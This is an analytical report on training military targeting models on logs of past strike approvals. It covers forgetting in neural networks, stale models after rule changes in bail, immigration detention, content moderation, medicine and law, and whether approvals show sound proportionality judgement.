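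Networks can lose much of what they learned earlier when they learn something new, which researchers call catastrophic forgetting. *What It Costs to Compose, Rebuild, and Correct Precomputed Memory* (2026) cites a 2024 image-classification study by Shen and colleagues, who kept updating a network as new data arrived. The network ended up about as accurate as one trained from scratch when they mixed all the earlier data into each update, but about 17 percentage points worse after ten stages when they mixed in none. Engineers normally want to prevent this loss, and their standard method is to mix in old data, which is known as replay. In a targeting model, replay would bring back period B's approvals with every update.

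New training can also reverse a habit completely. In *Does Fine-Tuning Undo Activation Steering?* (2026), researchers altered several language models to give shorter answers, then fine-tuned them (trained them further on a narrower set of examples). After fine-tuning on example answers, one model, SOLAR-10.7B, returned to its original answer length with no measurable trace of the alteration, while others kept more of it. After training based on human feedback instead, the altered models still averaged 59 tokens (words or parts of words) per answer, compared with 96 for unaltered models given the same training. The researchers concluded that results from one model may not apply to another.

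A model may retain earlier learning even after its behaviour changes. In *Two Timescales of Forgetting in Fine-tuning of Language Models*, Luo, Lee and colleagues (2026) trained a small language model on passages in English and French, then continued with English alone. The model had almost stopped writing French well before the hundredth update. Until about the hundredth update, the researchers could restore its French immediately by putting French text back into the training data. After that, its ability to relearn the language dropped sharply.

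They found a much wider gap with an artificial grammar. They trained models on the full grammar, deleted half of its rules, and continued training on sentences that used only the remaining half. The models soon stopped using the deleted rules, but lost the ability to interpret them only after orders of magnitude more training.

Luo and colleagues attribute the gap to two processes. Fine-tuning pushes the output steadily in one direction, so behaviour changes fast. The internal features behind the old behaviour wear away only through random noise in the updates, which adds up much more slowly. When the researchers tripled the learning rate, which sets the size of each update, the behaviour disappeared in about a third of the time and the features in about a ninth. Pulling the weights back towards their original values could preserve the features indefinitely.

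If targeting networks work in the same way, training on the current rule might correct their answers quickly, and they would then pass a test. For some time afterwards, though, training on a small batch of period B's approvals might bring the old answers back. *Representational Inertia* (2026) likewise finds that a fine-tuned language model can remain compatible with its predecessor's internal representations, which makes some trained behaviour reversible.

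Even long training on identical data may not erase the effects of a network's earlier training. Mutlu (2026), in *Behavioral Convergence Without Representational Convergence*, trained pairs of networks to read handwritten digits, starting both networks in each pair with the same weights. One learned the digits 0 to 4 and then 5 to 9, the other learned them in the opposite order, and both then received the same training on all ten. In 16 of 20 pairs, the two networks' accuracies came within 0.2 percentage points, but they still disagreed on about 3 percent of the test images. In a longer run with five pairs, the networks disagreed about as often after 50,000 updates of shared training.

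The correct label for each digit never changed in this experiment, so there were no outdated answers the networks could have retained. The experiment matters for targeting models because it showed that two networks with nearly equal accuracy can disagree on 3 percent of cases, which is not far below the 5 percent of nominations for which the two ceilings in the invented log give different results.

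*The Viscosity of Logic* (2026) also reports that language models' training history affected their scores on a measure of logic. Some models were trained at one setting throughout, and others were trained at a higher setting before switching to that one. Over five runs, the models that started at the higher setting scored lower, at −0.12 against +0.29. They also trained for twice as many steps, so the higher setting may not fully explain the difference.

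According to *Same accuracy, twice as fast* (2025), Ash and Adams found in 2020 that warm-started networks, which they kept training on data from the same source, ended up less accurate than networks they trained from scratch. *What Can Grokking Teach Us About Learning Under Nonstationarity?* (2025) suggests this may be because learned features are much harder to overwrite than random starting weights. But *On the Occurence of Critical Learning Periods in Neural Networks* (2025) reports that restarting the learning rate nearly closes the gap, and *Same accuracy, twice as fast* reports that continued training can match training from scratch with less computation. These methods restore accuracy on labels that were correct all along, so the results don't show whether they would also help a network abandon labels that have become wrong.

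In the forgetting experiments, the new training data also counted as evidence against the old behavior. In the bilingual experiment, for example, every English passage was an example of not writing French. Period C's log would lack this advantage, because an approval with two expected deaths is no evidence against approving a strike with ten. If only five of the log's roughly 1,900 nominations are refusals of ten-death cases, very little of the new training bears on those cases, and their scores may hardly change. Random noise might eventually erase the old rule, but there is no reason to expect it to produce the new ceiling. The evidence that networks forget quickly is therefore reassuring mainly when the log contains many refusals, which is also when discounting works.

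### When a strict rule outlives a loosening

A strict rule can persist in the same way after a government lawfully loosens it. Suppose the log contains only periods A and C, with 100 refusals of ten-death cases in each, and the ceiling then rises from three to fifteen. The model scores ten-death cases at zero. If staff rely on it to propose targets, no such case reaches an officer and no approval enters the log. Even if analysts find five such cases per period without the model, the score will take 40 periods to reach 50 percent.

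Valdrighi, Valera and Raimundo (2026), in *Performative Prediction with Selective Labels*, prove that a model can get stuck like this even if nothing in the world changes. Their proof uses an abstract example with two types of case, which can be illustrated with a lender whose applicants would all repay. The lender's model has one adjustable number, which raises the score of one type of applicant by as much as it lowers the score of the other. At the start, the lender accepts only the favoured type, which makes up 10 percent of applicants. All of them repay, so retraining on their results pushes the number to its maximum. The other 90 percent now get the lowest scores the model can give, and none of them has had a loan to repay. If the lender had seen everyone's results, retraining would have set the number to zero and everyone would have been accepted.

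Real changes in the rules could have produced a similar lag. A model trained on American decisions in Afghanistan from before Mattis dropped the proximity condition in 2017 might have kept ranking distant Taliban fighters low after they became permissible targets. No such model is publicly known, and any targets it missed would have been hard to notice, because officers don't review the cases that the software leaves out.

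Whether an old loose rule or an old strict rule lasts longer in a model may therefore depend on who proposes the targets. When software proposes them, an old loose rule causes it to show an officer forbidden cases, which the officer can refuse. An old strict rule causes it to leave out permitted cases, so the officer never gets the chance to approve them. When people propose the targets and the software only scores them, staff who know the current orders stop submitting forbidden cases after the rules are tightened, so the loose rule goes uncorrected. After the rules are loosened, staff begin to submit newly permitted cases, and each approval helps to correct the model.

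The two errors also have different consequences. A model that lags behind a loosening can cause a commander to miss a lawful strike, and troops or civilians may die if the surviving enemy fighters later attack them. But a higher ceiling permits strikes without requiring them. A model that lags behind a tightening recommends strikes that the command no longer lets its officers approve on their own authority, and an officer who trusts the recommendation may approve one anyway.

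## What happened in other fields when models outlived the rules behind their labels?

Courts, immigration offices, online platforms and medical societies also revise their rules while still using software built under the old ones. Researchers can study some of these revisions because they have the rule, its date and a record of what the software did next. None of these civilian cases closely matches a targeting model, and the best-known is an argument that nobody seems to have tested directly.

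### Bail tools and "zombie predictions"

A defendant whom an American court releases before trial may miss a hearing or commit a crime. Many courts estimate that risk with a statistical tool built on past cases. In the five years to 2018, legislators in all fifty states changed their pretrial systems, often to jail fewer poor, low-risk people, and many places made these tools central to the reform.

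Koepke and Robinson (2018), in *Danger Ahead*, argued that tools trained on data from before a reform make "zombie predictions". The old cases show how defendants behaved under the old system, so the tool can't account for anything the reform did to help people return to court. Suppose 20 of every 100 defendants with a certain record used to miss a hearing, and the number falls to 12 once the court starts sending reminders. A tool trained on the old cases still predicts 20 percent. If the court releases only people whose predicted risk is below 15 percent, it will keep jailing these defendants even though their actual risk is now below the cutoff.

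The bail example differs slightly from the invented strike log in what went out of date. A bail tool's label records whether the defendant returned, and the reform changed how often defendants return. A new ceiling changes strike approvals directly, because they are decisions rather than outcomes.

Defenders of the tools compare them with judges. *Risk Assessment as Policy in Immigration Detention Decisions* (Hausman, 2025) notes evidence that algorithms can predict missed hearings and new offences better than people do, so a tool with stale figures could still be an improvement. It may also still rank defendants correctly, because if reminders cut everyone's risk by the same proportion, the order stays the same and the court can correct the tool by moving its cut-off. But reminders presumably lower the risk more for people who forget a date than for people who mean to flee, which would make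 the old ranking wrong too.

A direct test would compare the predictions of a tool trained before a reform with a known date against what released defendants did after it. Researchers have more often studied how the tools affect judges. For example, *The Effect of Risk Assessment Scores on Judicial Behavior and Defendant Outcomes* (Sloan, Naufal and Caspers, 2018) compared defendants booked just before and just after a large Texas county introduced a risk score. That design can show how the score affected bond decisions, detention and reoffending, but not whether it overstated the risk. The harm from an outdated prediction also depends on whether anyone acts on it, and The Intercept (2020) described judges who appeared to ignore the tools' recommendations.

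### A detention tool that officials edited

Immigration and Customs Enforcement (ICE), the US agency that detains and deports immigrants, has used a risk tool nationally since January 2013. Officers ask each new detainee dozens of questions, according to the complaint in *New York Civil Liberties Union v. United States Immigration and Customs Enforcement*. The tool combines the answers with criminal and immigration records, adds up points, and rates the person's danger to the public and risk of fleeing as low, medium or high.

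Officials set the points and the recommendation for each combination of ratings, so they could change the policy without retraining anything. *Injustice and the Disappearance of Discretionary Detention under Trump* (Koulish and Evans, 2020) lists the four original recommendations: release, detention with the option of bond, detention without bond, and referral to a supervisor. An officer agreed or disagreed with the recommendation, and a supervisor made the final decision.

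In February 2015, under Barack Obama, officials removed the bond option. In 2014, detention with bond had made up 14 percent of decisions about people in the New York area whom the law allowed ICE to release. That share fell to 2.3 percent in 2015, and only one person received such a decision in 2016. Detention without bond rose from 60 percent of decisions in 2014 to 92 percent in 2015.

On 5 June 2017, the Trump administration removed the tool's release recommendation as well. The Department of Homeland Security said this was to align the tool with an executive order on immigration enforcement (Defense One, 2018). Hausman compared decisions just before and after that date and found that releases, including releases on bond, fell from about 10 percent of decisions to about 5 percent. The tool now recommended detention in more than nine of ten cases, yet officers overrode it only slightly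 more often than before, and supervisors became more likely to overrule them when they did. The same edit also changed the flight-risk scores and cut referrals to supervisors by two-thirds, so Hausman can't say how much of the fall in releases each change caused.

Unlike retraining a model, updating the tool required no new labels, and the old recommendation was gone the day the new version went in. But the update came a few months after the policy changed. Trump signed the executive order in January 2017, and about three weeks later the homeland security secretary told officers to treat all immigration violations alike. The tool kept recommending release for people it rated as low risk until June. In New York, the override rate for people with a low public-safety rating rose from about 15 percent in February to almost 40 percent in May, then dropped quickly once the new version arrived.

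This is the best-dated record of a recommendation continuing after the policy behind it had ended. People corrected the software in the direction their superiors wanted. The record doesn't show how many releases still resulted from the outdated advice, because the override rate also covers recommendations to detain.

Past decisions also influenced the tool, because ICE judged it partly by how often staff overrode it. This gave its designers a reason to adjust the scores until the recommendations matched what staff already did. Staff disagreed more often with low-risk ratings than with high-risk ones, and Koulish and Evans report that the designers responded by narrowing the low-risk group. The result was much like training a model on approvals, although no algorithm learned from labels.

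### Platforms that revised their rules

In January 2025 Meta, the owner of Facebook and Instagram, announced that it would allow more speech and make fewer mistakes in removing posts. Its automated systems had searched for all kinds of violations, but after the change they focused on illegal and severe ones, and Meta relied more on users to report lesser violations.

According to Meta's *Integrity Reports, First Quarter 2025* (2025), the company then audited its automated systems, switched off those that made too many mistakes, and raised the confidence that others needed before they could remove a post. It estimated that one to two of every ten removals in December 2024 may have been mistakes, and that by the end of March it had halved the number of mistakes in the United States. *Integrity Reports, Second Quarter 2025* (2025) put the reduction at more than 75 percent.

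These figures don't show whether classifiers trained on old labels kept applying the old rules. Meta was looking for fewer violations, and the digital rights group SMEX argues that this partly explains the fall in mistakes. Facebook acted on 3.4 million pieces of hateful content in the first quarter of 2025, the fewest since 2018, according to Engadget's *Facebook sees rise in violent content and harassment after policy changes*. A looser rule or a narrower search could explain that. More recently, Meta reported in *Integrity Reports, H1 2026* (2026) that it wrongly removed less than 0.1 percent of everything posted in a quarter. With hundreds of billions of posts, that could still be hundreds of millions of mistakes. Because this is a share of posts, it can't be compared with a share of removals.

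Raising a threshold is also an imprecise way to apply a new rule. If a classifier trained on old labels scores a newly permitted insult at 0.95 and a forbidden threat at 0.90, any threshold low enough to remove the threat will also remove the insult.

The closest civilian match to the invented log is an experiment from Xiaohongshu, a Chinese social platform. In *Case as Judge* (Lu, Li and colleagues, 2026), 20 moderators sorted 50,000 posts about relations between men and women into four levels of risk. Content-safety experts then wrote four exemptions, including one for people who are sad about a lost relationship but not hostile to anyone. The exemptions changed the labels of 10,000 posts, although the text of those posts stayed the same.

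The researchers compared several systems on both sets of labels. The table gives average precision. Precision is the share of the posts a system put at a risk level that belonged there. Recall, the share of the posts belonging at a level that the system put there, was within a point of these figures.

| System | Old policy | Revised policy |
|---|---|---|
| Language model fine-tuned on labelled posts | 77% | 65% |
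| Untuned language model with the policy in its instructions | 50% | 46% |
| Library of past posts, relabelled after the revision | 85% | 83% |

Lu and colleagues don't make clear whether they retrained the fine-tuned model after the revision, but a rough calculation suggests they didn't. If the model had kept all its old answers, it would have been right about 77 percent of the time on the four-fifths of posts whose labels hadn't changed, and right on the rest only by luck. That comes to about 63 percent overall, close to the measured 65 percent. Some of the loss probably has another cause, because the untuned model, which had learned no old labels from this data, also lost four points. The revised policy may have been harder to apply.

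The library held up best, but it also benefited most from staff work. It classifies a new post by a vote among the most similar past posts, which staff had already relabelled. A military that relabelled old cases under a new ceiling would be doing much the same. The experiment can't show how quickly a real platform would relabel its posts, because the revision was simulated and had no date.

A written instruction may not be enough to change a model's answers. *Alignment Inertia* (Barreto, Roesti and Tahaei, 2026), a study from eBay, tested whether two small language models would remove or allow posts, first with no policy and then with one that was looser or stricter than the models' usual answers. Llama-3.1-8B reversed 69 percent of its removals under the looser policy on medical claims, but only 10 percent of its decisions to allow a claim under the stricter one. Further training on examples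 of the new policy reduced the rate of reversals in six of eight tests, though the researchers had run short of examples in three of those six.

The study probably overstates this resistance. It counts every post the model had allowed as a conflict with the stricter policy, even posts that policy also allows. After further training on the stricter hate-speech policy, Llama switched to removal for 75 percent of the posts marked as hate speech and 79 percent of those marked offensive, but for only 5 percent of those marked as neither, which presumably should have stayed up. The models' habits also came from their general training, not from labels made under an earlier platform rule.

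### Withdrawn medical advice and amended law

Medical societies date their guidelines and replace them openly, so researchers can count how often a model gives the old answer. In *Large Language Models Lack Temporal Awareness of Medical Knowledge*, Guan, Jin and colleagues (2026) collected pairs of guidelines that the same organisation had issued on the same topic. They wrote 721 multiple-choice questions from the differences. Each question offered the current recommendation, the outdated one, two plausible wrong answers and "I don't know".

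| Model | Current answer | Outdated answer | Either wrong answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 70.7% | 15.1% | 2.9% |
| GPT-4.1 | 71.1% | 16.9% | 3.1% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 54.9% | 25.3% | 14.0% |
| Llama-3.2-3B | 53.6% | 27.1% | 15.6% |

(In the remaining cases the model said it didn't know or gave no valid answer.)

When GPT-5 erred, it usually gave an answer that had once been correct, as the last two columns show. It chose the other two wrong answers, combined, about a fifth as often as the outdated one. If its errors had been random, it would have chosen them twice as often as the outdated one. Newer models may do better overall, but their makers also train them on large archives of older text.

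Accuracy declined gradually for more recent guidelines, rather than dropping at a model's training cutoff. Guan and colleagues suggest that newer recommendations appear less often in the training text because other writers have had less time to cite them. This would resemble a targeting model having few labels from a short policy period. Letting the models search the medical literature changed their accuracy on current guidelines by between −3 and +6 points. In one failure, the model retrieved the right guideline along with other documents that may have conflicted with it, then answered wrongly.

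The models were even worse at applying the rule of a given year. When asked what an earlier guideline had recommended, they were right between a quarter and a little over half as often as on current guidelines. An investigator who wanted to judge an old decision by the rule in force at the time would need a model that could do this.

An earlier study found a higher rate of outdated answers, but its evidence is weaker. *Facts Fade Fast* (Vladika, Dhaini and Matthes, 2025) tested eight models on 512 medical questions on which Cochrane, an organisation that reviews medical research, had changed its verdict. In 2011, for instance, a review found too little evidence that long-term antibiotics prevent repeated urinary infections in children, but a 2019 review found that they may help. The models gave the outdated verdict 32 to 41 percent of the time. But random guessing would have produced it 33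 percent of the time, because there were only three possible verdicts (supported, refuted and not enough information).

More usefully, Vladika and colleagues also searched the public training data of OLMo 2, one of the eight models, for the reviews' titles. The oldest reviews appeared most often and the newest least often. If a model weights answers by how often they appear in its training data, as the mixture formula implies, old verdicts had an advantage before training began.

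There is less evidence from law. Until India amended its Specific Relief Act in 2018, courts had discretion over whether to make a party carry out a contract. After the amendment, they were supposed to order it, with some exceptions. John, Singh and Panachakel (2026), in *Can Legal AI Know When It Is Wrong?*, gave three chatbots 60 disputes adapted from established cases, with names and dates removed. Of the ten disputes about the amendment and related changes, ChatGPT, running GPT-5.2, decided seven correctly, Perplexity six and Meta AI five. All three scored between 80 and 100 percent on two groups of questions about long-settled contract law.

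Meta AI often applied the rule from before the amendment. Across all 60 disputes, 32 percent of its answers were wrong but rated nine or ten out of ten for confidence. John and colleagues suspect that older judgments outweighed the newer statute because there were so many of them, but they had no access to the training data. With ten cases, one lucky guess changes a score by ten points. The law was also unsettled, because India's Supreme Court ruled in 2022 that the amendment did not apply to older contracts, then recalled that ruling in 2024.

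Models can also miss the repeal of a rule even when they are given the text that repeals it. *Do LLMs Truly "Understand" When a Precedent Is Overruled?* (Zhang, Savelka and Ashley, 2025) tested five models on the full text of US Supreme Court decisions that explicitly overruled earlier ones. When asked whether a decision had overruled a named case, GPT-5 correctly answered yes for 75 percent of 236 pairs, and the next best model did so for 42 percent. This tests reading, and a model that fails it might still never apply the overruled precedent. But the results suggest that adding the latest order to a model's instructions may not be enough if the order is long and mentions the rule it replaces.

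### What carries over to targeting

The immigration case is the most relevant to how military officers would respond to a targeting model. Before the 2017 edit, ICE officers overrode well over half of the tool's release recommendations and almost none of its detention recommendations. Hausman knows of no other setting in which judges followed advice to detain so consistently, and thinks the ICE officers' lack of independence may explain the difference. Military officers also answer to superiors. If they believe their command wants more strikes, they may correct a model that is stricter than the current rules and leave a looser one alone, much as ICE staff corrected the tool in the spring of 2017.

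The medical results support the arithmetic of pooled labels, but a military has more control over its training data than the developers of a general language model. Those developers can't control how often people repeat an old guideline. A military chooses which strike decisions to train on, and it could label each one with its date and the ceiling that applied. An old rule should therefore be easier to keep out of a targeting model than out of a chatbot, if the records exist.

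A targeting model's answers would be easier to check than those in the civilian cases in one respect and harder in another. Anyone who has the forecast and the order can use simple arithmetic to check whether a recommendation respects the ceiling, which takes less judgement than sorting posts by hostility. Checking whether ten deaths would be excessive is harder, because no later event settles whether a strike was proportionate, whereas a bail court eventually finds out whether a released defendant came back.

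Rules of engagement are usually secret, and even for civilian models, much of the evidence came from people who went looking for it. The public didn't know in 2015 that ICE's tool had stopped recommending bond. *Manipulating Risk* (Evans and Koulish, 2020) was the first paper to publish the tool's scoring method, and the New York figures come from a freedom of information request. A defence ministry could refuse a similar request on security grounds, so an outdated targeting model might stay in use for years without any outsider being able to tell.

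ICE's files include the people it released as well as those it detained, and platforms can sample the posts they left up, but strike logs may have few refusals, for the reasons already given. Civilian systems also get corrections from the people they harm. Users can appeal when Meta removes a post, and Meta restores some posts after appeal. An immigrant whom ICE can lawfully release may challenge the detention before a judge, though this can take weeks or months. Each successful appeal or challenge adds a label that contradicts the software's output. In the invented case, the family next door to the building cannot appeal before the strike, and if the strike kills them, the log still records an approval.

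## Should past approvals count as evidence of sound moral judgement?

A developer who trains a model on strike approvals treats each one as the right answer. If the model only has to match the orders in force, an approval is right when it followed those orders. But the developer might also want the model to learn from experienced officers when a target justifies the deaths a strike would cause. The model can learn this from approvals only if they are evidence of sound moral judgement.

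### Three views of an approval

Commanders can fall short of what is reasonable, and a record of their past approvals doesn't show which of them did. This is a problem for what might be called the judgement view, which holds that a large record of experienced officers' decisions is a good source for a machine's standards because it contains practical wisdom that no written rule captures. The law seems to support that view. *Out of the Loop* (Schmitt and Thurnher, 2013) quotes the Red Cross commentary on the 1977 protocol, which makes proportionality above all a question of "common sense and good faith for military commanders". Lawyers also assess a strike by asking what a reasonable commander would have decided with the same information, which makes thousands of commanders' decisions look like the obvious place to find the standard, even though some of them may not meet it.

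On the permission view, an approval given under orders is evidence of what the orders allowed, not of what the officer thought right. Dorsey (2025), in *Proportionality under Pressure*, quotes an Israeli operator who told +972 Magazine that anyone who had worn a Hamas uniform in the past year or two could be bombed without special permission, even if 20 civilians would be killed. In practice, the operator said, "the principle of proportionality did not exist". This is one anonymous account, and the Israeli military maintains that its methods follow the law. If the account is accurate, that unit's approvals show little beyond the casualty limit it was given.

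The permission view goes too far as a general claim. Schmitt and Thurnher point out that whichever commander has authority over a strike must still weigh the harm against the military advantage, and that subordinates must disobey a manifestly unlawful order. An approval should therefore involve some judgement, even if a hurried officer exercised very little.

According to the stakes view, the right answer changes because proportionality depends on military advantage. Schmitt and Thurnher imagine an attack on a command facility that would kill five civilians. Destroying the facility brings a larger advantage early in a war than when the enemy is in disarray and close to defeat. A higher ceiling on civilian casualties in one campaign may therefore be a sound response to more valuable targets, and a model that learned to treat either period's approvals as mistakes would be wrong.

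JURIST's *Gaza Exposes the Limits and Dangers of IHL's Proportionality Rule* (2025) objects to a common extension of this view. The law weighs civilian harm against the concrete advantage of a single attack, so an army cannot count the survival of the state as part of that advantage. A senior Israeli officer had used a similar argument about the state's survival to defend the looser rules of October 2023.

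The objection doesn't undermine Schmitt and Thurnher's example, because the stage of a war can change what destroying one headquarters would achieve. But the importance of winning the war can't be added to the value of every target. Israel's order of 7 October raised the limit to 20 for all Hamas and Islamic Jihad fighters, whatever their rank. The stakes view could justify that only if killing even a junior fighter asleep at home had become far more valuable overnight. The November revision fits the view better, because it lowered the limit for low-ranking fighters who posed no imminent threat to Israeli infantry, a distinction that concerns what an attack would achieve.

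### Two pairs of cases

Two pairs of cases involving the invented building, with ten expected deaths next door, help compare the three views. In the first pair, the enemy commander does the same job in March and May, and only the ceiling changes, from five to fifteen. In the second pair, the ceiling stays at fifteen and the forecast at ten, but the commander's role changes. He is directing an offensive in May, but by September his force has collapsed and he commands almost nobody.

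| View | Ceiling rises, advantage stays the same | Advantage falls, ceiling stays the same |
|---|---|---|
| Judgement | The officer's opinion of the strike stays the same | The officer may now refuse |
| Permission | The answer follows the ceiling | The officer still approves |
| Stakes | Nothing about the target justifies the higher ceiling | A sound officer may now refuse |

The second pair is the better test because an officer who approves in May and refuses in September, under the same ceiling, must be responding to something else. An officer who approves both times may just be using the authority he has, although he could also believe the strike is worth ten lives even in September.

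In the first pair, the officer had no power to approve the strike in March, so his refusal doesn't show that he thought it wrong. He may have considered it justified in both months. A phone call in March asking for higher authority, like those Peter Gersten made during the campaign against Islamic State, would be evidence that he did.

Cases that both ceilings allow provide a cleaner test of whether the ceiling affects officers' opinions as well as their authority. An officer could approve a strike with four expected deaths in both March and May. Suppose officers approved 60 percent of such strikes under the ceiling of five and 90 percent under the ceiling of fifteen, with similar targets and military advantages. They had gained no new permission for those strikes, so the higher ceiling, or the mood that came with it, would have changed what they thought acceptable.

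### Why approvals alone seldom settle it

Let *c* be the forecast of civilian deaths, *k* the ceiling, and *t* the largest number of deaths the officer would accept for this target, given its military advantage. Leaving aside other reasons for refusing, the officer approves only if *c* is no greater than *k* and no greater than *t*:

approval if *c* ≤ min(*k*, *t*)

The judgement view concerns *t*, but the log records only the effect of the smaller of *t* and *k*. Suppose one officer would accept 12 deaths to kill the enemy commander and another would accept 100. Both refuse the ten-death strike in March, when *k* is 5, and both approve it in May, when *k* is 15. Their entries are identical, though most people would judge the two officers very differently.

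An approval shows that *t*, the most harm the officer would accept, is at least as high as the forecast, but not how much higher. A refusal above the ceiling shows nothing about *t*. A refusal puts an upper limit on *t* only when the ceiling allowed the strike.

The log may not contain the military advantage either, because none of the entries described earlier from the American damage estimate form records what the strike would achieve. Even if someone added it, ceilings and stakes tend to change together. In October 2023, Israel's high command raised the ceiling within hours of an attack that also changed the military situation. If every approval under the high ceiling comes from a time of high stakes, an investigator can't tell from the answers alone which of the two the officers were responding to. The investigator would also need cases in which only one changed, or the officers' reasons.

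### Can examples teach proportionality?

The legal scholar Taylor Woodcock, whose work Dorsey cites, argues that software which recommends whether an attack is proportionate would be unfit for purpose even with good data, because proportionality judgements are contextual, qualitative and value-laden.

A model's output for a new attack depends on how well the attack matches patterns in past ones, but a commander has to judge the attack on its own circumstances. For example, some of the people near a target may be taking part in the fighting, and harm to them doesn't count as civilian harm in the proportionality assessment. Woodcock argues that adding data doesn't solve this, because the relevant background includes the campaign's aims and the institution's own strategy and limits. Civilian deaths and military advantage also have no common unit. Well-informed people may differ within a range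 of reasonable judgements, and officers learn that range through training, experience and contact with one another. Finally, the decision requires someone to value human life, which people can do because they are sentient and mortal.

A draft resolution of the Parliamentary Assembly of the Council of Europe (2022) similarly bases these judgements on values and interpretations of the situation "rather than numbers or technical indicators". Woodcock does not reject all targeting software. Systems that only supply information raise problems of reliability, bias and opacity, but they leave the proportionality judgement to people.

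Commanders also learn from past cases, which qualifies the point about context. But unlike a model that outputs only a score of 0.75, a commander can explain why today's case differs from last month's, and a lawyer can challenge that explanation.

Woodcock's account of reasonableness partly supports the judgement view. If officers learn what is reasonable from shared practice, a record of that practice should contain part of the standard. But the record would also reflect the orders they were given. Officers who learned the job under a ceiling of twenty may sincerely disagree about what is reasonable with those who learned it under a ceiling of zero.

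One philosophical objection is that examples may not be able to teach a prohibition at all. On Paul Boghossian's account, a person follows a rule only if they accept it and their acceptance explains what they do. Someone who happens to wear shoes while typing complies with an imaginary rule that typists must wear shoes, but isn't following it. A model trained only on examples of lawful conduct would at best learn a pattern resembling the absolute ban on deliberately attacking civilians, and that pattern may hold only when other things are equal.

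The rules "never deliberately attack civilians" and "never deliberately attack civilians unless the advantage is enormous" give the same answer unless the advantage is enormous. If the log has no case with an enormous advantage, training a model to match the labels can't establish which rule the officers were following. The model's first such case would then come when it is in use.

Militaries need software that complies with the law and don't need to settle whether it accepts the law, but compliance on recorded cases doesn't guarantee compliance on new ones. Some objections to relying on past approvals also assume that neural networks cope badly with anything unlike their training data. Current models cope much better than older ones did, and a developer can state the ban to a language model in words. The problem of the two rules remains for any model that has to infer the ban from approvals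 alone.

### When the number comes first

Dorsey argues that armed forces were replacing judgement with numbers long before they had AI. In Vietnam, the US military's Hamlet Evaluation System scored the progress of pacification using measures such as enemy presence and government control, but subjective inputs and manipulated data undermined the scores. In Dorsey's account, the casualty ceiling did the same by putting a fixed number on a question that the law leaves to judgement in each case. She expects AI to reinforce the habit because its output appears statistically optimal and comes at a speed that discourages questions.

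Her most important point for training data is about anchoring, the tendency of a first number to pull later judgements towards it. A forecast of ten deaths might look moderate under a ceiling of fifteen but extreme under a ceiling of five. If so, the ceiling affects *t* as well as *k*, and even an approval the officer believed in would partly reflect the orders then in force. The comparison of four-death cases could detect this.

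Dorsey presents anchoring as a risk, not as a measured effect in officers working under a ceiling. Van Aaken's *Framing Effects in Proportionality Analysis* offers contrary evidence from constitutional law, reporting that the wording of a problem had very little effect on judges weighing proportionality. But the same judges were susceptible to other biases in unrelated decisions, and a courtroom is much calmer than an operations centre.

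Dorsey also quotes a 2024 warning from the International Committee of the Red Cross that algorithms "trained in overly permissive targeting rules" would cause death and destruction among civilians faster and on a larger scale. The warning is conditional and names no system, but it implies that a model can learn permissive rules.

### Are people any more reliable?

Defenders of machines answer that human judgement is a poor benchmark. Heller (2023) lists its limits, including cognitive and social biases, physical exhaustion and negative emotions. Marco Sassòli, a professor of international law who has seen many violations in real wars, writes that his first feeling about autonomous weapons is hope. In *Autonomous Weapons and International Humanitarian Law* (Sassòli, 2014), he argues that a robot can't hate or fear, and that an engineer in a peaceful workplace is more likely to respect the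 law than a soldier under fire. He also directly disagrees with Woodcock by denying that targeting requires any subjective value judgement that a machine couldn't make.

Experiments support part of this criticism. *Unreliable Protection* (Statman, Sulitzeanu-Kenan and colleagues, 2020) tested how people apply proportionality. According to the Israel Democracy Institute's *Study Reveals*, the researchers gave two wartime scenarios to 289 academic experts from 11 countries, 234 American and Israeli officers and 960 US citizens, and asked how much harm to civilians would be legitimate. The experts and officers, unlike the lay people, responded well to the relevant facts. But they did not agree on how many deaths were excessive. Raanan Sulitzeanu-Kenan said the experts could not help the researchers find a coefficient for converting military value into a permitted number of deaths, as the researchers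 had hoped.

*Facts, Preferences, and Doctrine*, an earlier experimental study by Sulitzeanu-Kenan, Kremnitzer and Alon, also found that experts' judgements of targeted killings changed with the facts that ought to matter. It tested 331 lawyers and legal academics.

These results suggest a limited role for the judgement view, because a record of approvals may be a fair guide to which facts should make a strike more or less acceptable but a bad guide to how many civilian deaths are too many. If half the officers would accept three deaths for a certain target and half would accept fifteen, a model trained on their answers would score a ten-death strike at 50 percent. It would then apply that score to every similar case, although none of the officers was undecided. *In Bello Proportionality*, a philosophical response to the experiment, concludes that such wide disagreement casts serious doubt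 on the experts' ability to give practical guidance. It suggests understanding proportionality through virtue ethics, which focuses on the character of the person deciding.

The Israeli officers in the survey, published three years before the order of 7 October, tolerated fewer civilian deaths than the American ones. If the officers who used the new authority thought like those in the survey, they may have approved many strikes more because they were allowed to than because they thought the strikes were right. But the attack of 7 October may have changed their minds, in which case their approvals reflected what they now believed, and a log would not show the difference.

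Another reply to Woodcock and Dorsey is that a number can be lawful if people choose it carefully. Schmitt and Thurnher propose giving an autonomous weapon a maximum level of civilian harm for each type of target. They think accepting one civilian death to destroy an enemy tank would generally be reasonable in intense fighting. The limit would have to be either very conservative or adjustable. For instance, it could rise if the tank was part of a large concentration, or depend on whether the tank was heading towards or away from the front. A commander who thought a tank wasn't worth even one civilian life at that stage of the war would not launch a weapon with a fixed limit.

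Schmitt and Thurnher's argument is a reasonable defence of numerical limits, but it gives little support to learning those limits from past approvals. They require a human to decide beforehand that a limit generally satisfies proportionality, and they adjust it according to the military advantage of the attack. A limit inferred from past approvals might instead reflect a ceiling that a government set for political reasons. Sassòli adds that the system would need constant updates about military advantage, and a record of last year's decisions can't provide them.

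### What restraint reveals

The law of war permits attacks on legitimate targets but never requires anyone to carry them out. In *Programmed to Obey*, Shany and Shereshevsky (2025) base a case against autonomous weapons on this freedom to hold back. They cite George Orwell, who saw an enemy soldier in the Spanish Civil War running along the top of a trench, half-dressed and holding up his trousers. Orwell admitted that he was a poor shot, but he held his fire partly because a man in that state was "visibly a fellow-creature". Shooting him would have been lawful, so a weapon that always used the full force the law permits would have fired.

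Shany and Shereshevsky see decision support systems as morally different because a person still makes the choice. But a model trained only on approvals would have no examples of a person choosing to spare someone. Orwell's decision not to shoot a soldier who was holding up his trousers as he ran might never be logged, because nobody had nominated the soldier as a target. If it were logged, it would be recorded as a 0, and the features would not include the trousers, which were Orwell's reason for not shooting.

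Refusals within the ceiling are still the best evidence of judgement a log is likely to contain. Suppose again that officers in period B of the invented log refused a fifth of the ten-death cases. The ceiling can't explain those 120 refusals. Some officers may have set themselves a lower limit, or there may have been a practical cause, such as a shortage of aircraft, so the refusals are useful as evidence only if someone recorded the reason. A model with a 50 percent cut-off would still put such cases forward, because officers approved four-fifths of them.

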